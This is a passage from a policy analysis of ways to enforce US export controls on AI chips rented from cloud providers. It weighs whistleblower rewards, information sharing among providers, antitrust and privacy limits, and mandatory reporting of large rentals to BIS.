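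The bill's supporters point to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has rewarded tips about securities fraud since 2011. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief in favor of the bill, credits the SEC's program with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. That figure doesn't show how many of the violations the SEC would have found without the tips.

Dyck and colleagues offer better evidence that rewards raise detection. Whistleblowers can collect large awards for exposing fraud against the federal government, which pays for much of American health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, and a nurse may notice a false bill more easily than a factory worker would notice false accounts, but the difference is large and is what one would expect if money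 matters. Nobody has comparable evidence for export controls.

Rewards may attract false tips. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. BIS, with its small staff, would struggle to handle that many tips. The government pays only after collecting a penalty, so a false tip earns nothing, but sending a guess takes little effort. The SEC requires people who want an award to sign their claims under penalty of perjury, and it can bar those who repeatedly file frivolous ones. BIS could adopt the same rules.

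Some accurate tips could still do harm. An employee might report a Singapore startup because its founders are Chinese, although the license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its founders' nationality. If BIS began an inquiry, the provider might drop the startup to be safe. BIS could reduce this risk by publishing exactly what counts as a violation and closing weak cases before contacting the provider.

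A share of the penalty also gives an employee a reason to wait while an illegal contract grows. FinCEN's proposal would create a different delay, a 120-day waiting period for certain compliance and fiduciary staff, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Increase Whistleblower Incentives*. The wait would give a company time to act on what its compliance officers find, though Danske took much longer to act on its whistleblower's warnings. A customer training an AI model could finish in 120 days, so a waiting period for chip cases should probably be shorter.

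### Letting competitors compare suspicions

Cloud providers have no regular way to warn each other about a customer they have refused. Banks, by contrast, can tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

A bank that wants to take part registers with FinCEN and confirms that the other bank has registered too. It can then ask why the other bank closed a furniture importer's account. The law protects both banks from lawsuits over the exchange if they keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as reporting a crime or deciding whether to accept a customer. Neither can reveal whether it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR), but they can discuss the transactions that worried them.

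Suppose five cloud providers each have a 50 percent chance of recognizing a front company, and the company applies to one after another until one accepts it. It will find a provider about 97 percent of the time. If every provider learned of the first refusal and followed it, the company would succeed only half the time. Its owners could register a new company and try again, so providers would also need to compare addresses, bank accounts and directors' names.

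Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. A lawful startup that one provider wrongly refuses can usually go to another, but not if all five follow the first decision. Providers should therefore share what they saw, such as the emails from Shenzhen, and let each other judge it. The startup would also need some way to learn what was shared and correct it, so banks' secrecy about SARs would be a poor model.

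A voluntary system would also miss the customers that matter most. A provider that has refused a customer loses nothing by warning its competitors, and may be glad that they can't take the business, but a provider that keeps a customer despite doubts has no such reason to share them. A provider that prefers not to know about a profitable applicant can also skip the query. BIS could deal with this by requiring a query before any rental above, say, a quarter of the license threshold.

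Antitrust law is an obstacle to sharing customer information, because a few hyperscalers have much of the market. If they exchange lists of customers and the capacity each one wants, they could use the lists to divide up the market or raise prices. An agreement not to serve a certain company could also be an illegal boycott. In 2015, Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats, without permitting them to fix prices, and it could write a similar one for chips. Until then, providers could reduce the risk by leaving out prices and contract terms, sending queries through an independent body, and each deciding separately whether to serve a customer. They could also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan.

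U.S. privacy law leaves providers some room to share customer information with each other. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider can volunteer to the government, but generally lets it give other companies account records that don't include the content of communications. European law is stricter about personal data, which would include the names of a startup's owners and directors. Many contracts also promise customers confidentiality, so providers would need new contract terms or a law like section 314(b) to protect them from lawsuits.

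Nvidia may already be collecting similar information for its own reasons. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia makes smaller cloud companies disclose their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia could notice if the same customer planned to rent 400 chips from each of two companies. But Nvidia is a poor choice to run such a system for the government, because it earns money when those companies grow, and the companies depend on it for chips and may not be free to refuse its demands.

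### Sending the data to the government

BIS could collect facts instead of relying on anyone's suspicions. Much as banks report every large cash deposit, cloud providers could report every customer that rents more than 3 million TPP (about 190 H100s), which is a quarter of the license threshold. The report could give the customer's stated headquarters and ultimate parent, the account used to pay the bills and the amount of computing power rented.

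BIS could then see that one customer had rented 400 H100s from each of two providers, when each provider would know only about its own rental. If the customer used two names, a shared bank account might still connect them. BIS could also compare the reports with intelligence it cannot give to companies. If reporting covered data centers in the United States, BIS would learn how much computing power restricted companies rent there.

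The provider would still collect the ownership information, so a customer's lie could enter the government's records unchecked. But a provider that left the field for the customer's ultimate parent blank would be easy to spot, and one that knowingly entered a false answer would commit a crime. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require foreign cloud companies to use tracking software. Such software can help establish where chips are but not who ultimately rents them.

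Lawful customers would lose some confidentiality. If a drug company triples the number of chips it rents, a competitor who finds out could guess that it has started a large research project. The export control law generally protects information that companies give BIS from public disclosure, but confidential government records can still be leaked or stolen. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the Commerce Secretary's email, and they would presumably want a list of everyone renting large amounts of AI computing power. BIS could limit the damage by collecting capacity in broad ranges, deleting old reports and never asking for code or data.

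Foreign customers may worry more about how the US government could lawfully use the information. The Commerce Department helps American companies win business abroad, so a Malaysian AI company could reasonably object to telling the department how much computing power it uses. Strictly barring BIS from sharing the information with the rest of the department might reassure some customers. Others would move to a provider that doesn't report to Washington, possibly a Chinese one.

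Host governments are likely to object too, although few have said much about the new American rule. Singapore is still reviewing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). European governments already worry that American law can reach data held by American cloud providers in Europe. A requirement to send Washington regular reports on local companies would strengthen the case for using European providers.

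The United States faced a similar problem when it passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act in 2010, which made foreign banks report accounts held by Americans or lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Privacy laws in many countries prevented banks from complying. The United States then signed agreements with more than 100 governments. Under most of these agreements, banks report to their own government, which passes the information to the United States. Some foreign banks dropped their American customers anyway to avoid the trouble.

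If Malaysia collected reports from data centers and forwarded them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), local companies might accept the arrangement more readily. But Malaysia wants investment in data centers, so its officials could be as reluctant as a provider to question a large customer. BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule, and that it may restrict imports from them or require more licenses for their chips. These threats might persuade a government to forward the reports, but not necessarily to check them. The United States could also offer information in return, but Singapore's police got little American help in the Megaspeed case, which gives Singapore less reason to agree to a new reporting system.
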